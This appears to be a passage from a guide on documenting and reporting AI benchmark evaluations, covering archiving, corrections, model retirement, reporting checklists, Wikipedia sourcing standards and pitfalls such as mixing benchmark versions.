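Plans sometimes have to change, and readers can judge a change if the author reports it. *IatroBench* (2026), a test of whether models leave out important medical information, includes a table of every departure from its registration. The registered rule excluded empty answers, but the researchers counted GPT-5.2's empty answers as omissions. Under the original rule, one of the main predictions held for five of six models but not for GPT-5.2. Readers who disagree with the researchers' choice can use that result.

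### Saving, reviewing and correcting the record

Leaderboard scores change, so the observer should save a dated copy of the page in a public web archive instead of relying on a link alone. Archives often miss tables that a page loads separately, so the observer should then open the copy to check that the scores are there. It is safer to download the table as a file too.

The transcripts and code belong in a repository that issues a permanent identifier, such as a DOI, which still leads to the record if its web address changes. If the test questions have to stay private, the observer can publish a checksum of the file that contains them. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does. When the observer later releases the file, anyone can recompute the checksum to confirm that the questions are the original ones.

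In the record, authors should also disclose any financial interest they have in the result, who paid for the work and who provided access to the models. They should also disclose whether a company had the right to approve the text, as OpenAI did for METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. An outside review is most useful if the record includes the reviewer's name and exactly what they checked, because "reviewed by experts" could mean anything from a recalculation of every score to a quick read of the introduction.

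Mistakes will still get through, so the record needs a dated list of corrections. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), for example, openly withdrew its finding about which models the researchers could reach, because their program might have timed out while a model was still reasoning. The original claim should stay visible beside the correction, or people who cited it won't be able to tell what changed.

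### What remains checkable after a model is withdrawn

The same study shows how quickly a result can become impossible to repeat. The researchers tested eight model variants, and a month later the service they had used withdrew four of them, including the one that had come second.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) examined 8,931 mentions of AI models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. For models with a known date, the average gap was about 18 months. The study found 182 papers citing the base version of GPT-5, whose retirement date was December 2026, 16 months after its release.

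*Language Models as a Service* (2023) argues that once a model is gone, trust in an experiment depends on the stored data and on how reliable the test method is. If the observer kept every answer, others can rescore them, look for faulty questions and recalculate the average. They can also apply a corrected answer key, as long as the questions haven't changed. But they can't check whether the model would give the same answers again or how it would respond to a different prompt. They also can't rerun the test to look for signs that the observer left out failed attempts.

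An observer who wants to compare today's model with next year's should therefore run today's many times now. Models whose developers release the weights (the numbers that training produces) are easier to preserve, because anyone can keep a copy. Even then, the record has to describe the software that ran the model, since the same weights can give different results on different services.

### Reporting standards

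An observer can adapt an existing format to report all this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist of 28 criteria for reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. Most of the criteria would suit a mathematics test equally well, including those on the exact model version, the number of runs, the uncertainty of the score and whether the authors chose their thresholds before the test. One criterion covers what evidence would have changed the conclusion and whether the authors registered this in advance.

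*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the checklist to reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind from spring 2025. None of the three stated concretely what would have falsified its conclusions, although these were among the most detailed reports available at the time. An observer who fills in the "what would overturn it" row is therefore including something that leading companies left out.

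STREAM grades only how well a report describes a test. A badly designed test can get full marks if the authors describe it completely.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) presents a shared file format for results, developed by the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who want to improve how people report AI evaluations. Each record shows whether the model's developer, an independent party or the contributor ran the test. It has separate fields for the date of the test and the date of the record, and it marks unknown settings as unknown instead of filling in a default.

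These details can explain large differences between scores. LLaMA 65B has scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, the exam-style benchmark, because different people tested it with different harnesses. The coalition's database keeps both results and names the harness for each. It never edits a record after accepting it. If a contributor finds a mistake, the database adds a new record linked to the old one, or marks the old one as retracted and gives the reason.

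Private observers can contribute too. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to display a score on the model's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with a link to the full record. The automatic checks on new records cover the format and the required fields, so an accepted record may still be wrong. Batzner and colleagues found that 98% of the results in the database are missing the name of the service that ran the model.

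### Would Wikipedia accept it?

Wikipedia's editors have to decide which sources strangers may rely on, so their rules are a useful test of whether other people can cite a claim. In April 2024, their verifiability policy rejected most self-published material, including blogs, social media posts and company websites. It made an exception for established experts whose work in the same field had appeared in reliable, independent publications.

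A company's own page may support statements about the company if they are not exceptional or too self-serving. An editor could cite OpenAI's launch post for Astra's release date, but not for a claim that Astra is the best mathematician in the world. The policy requires several high-quality sources for an exceptional claim.

The policy also forbids editors to combine sources to reach a new conclusion, so an editor could not cite LEAP's forecast and Epoch's score to conclude that AI had beaten the forecast. The evidence file makes that comparison, but if the observer publishes it on a personal blog, Wikipedia editors will probably reject it as a source even if every number is right. The observer could instead offer the file to a journal or newspaper, or ask the Forecasting Research Institute to publish the comparison.

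A claim can pass Wikipedia's test and still be false. A respected newspaper may repeat a company's score without checking it, and a Wikipedia editor could then cite the newspaper. A careful blog post with all its data attached would fail the test, although it is much easier to check.

### Common failures

| Failure | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Cherry-picked tests | The author reports a few benchmarks but doesn't say which others were considered |
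| An expectation chosen afterwards | The forecast has no date, or the claim is about "people" while the forecast comes from one small group |
| Mixed benchmark versions | The version is missing, or the score jumps when the test changes |
| A company's claim cited as an independent finding | Every link leads back to the company's own page |

Mixing versions can hide progress as well as exaggerate it. Reed and colleagues describe a virology test with two forms. In the easier form, which OpenAI used, the model has to choose one correct answer, and OpenAI's models o1 and o3 both scored 59%. In the form that the test's developer recommends, the model has to find all the correct answers, and o1 scored 35% and o3 44%. The easier form alone shows no progress, and comparing o1's 59% with o3's 44% would make the newer model look much worse.

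The same mistake can distort comparisons with people. To show why human scores are useful, Reed and colleagues added them to a chart of results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the virology test, the human scores came from the harder form and the model's from the easier one, which makes the model look better. Reed and colleagues disclosed this below the chart, but anyone who copies only the chart will leave out the warning.

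### Publishing now or waiting for confirmation

Publishing quickly lets others repeat the test while the model is still available. But thousands of people may share a claim before it turns out to be wrong, and many of them may never see the correction. Kevin Weil wrongly announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, a mistake he could have avoided by first messaging Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them.

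The observer can publish in stages. The transcripts, scores and cautious wording can go out on the first day, with a note that nobody has confirmed them yet. The moderate wording can wait until an outsider has repeated the test or checked the files. The observer has less reason to wait if they registered the question in advance, because the rule for settling it was public before the result.

How long to wait also depends on whether a correction could change the conclusion. When METR lowered its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon in March 2026, the new figure was still far above what the older seven-month trend implied, so anyone who had published the first figure would have had to correct only the number. GPT-5.2's score on LiveCodeBench Pro was riskier to cite because the model had solved only 5 of 15 problems. If it had solved three fewer, its score would have been 13%, just below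 the experts' forecast of 14%.
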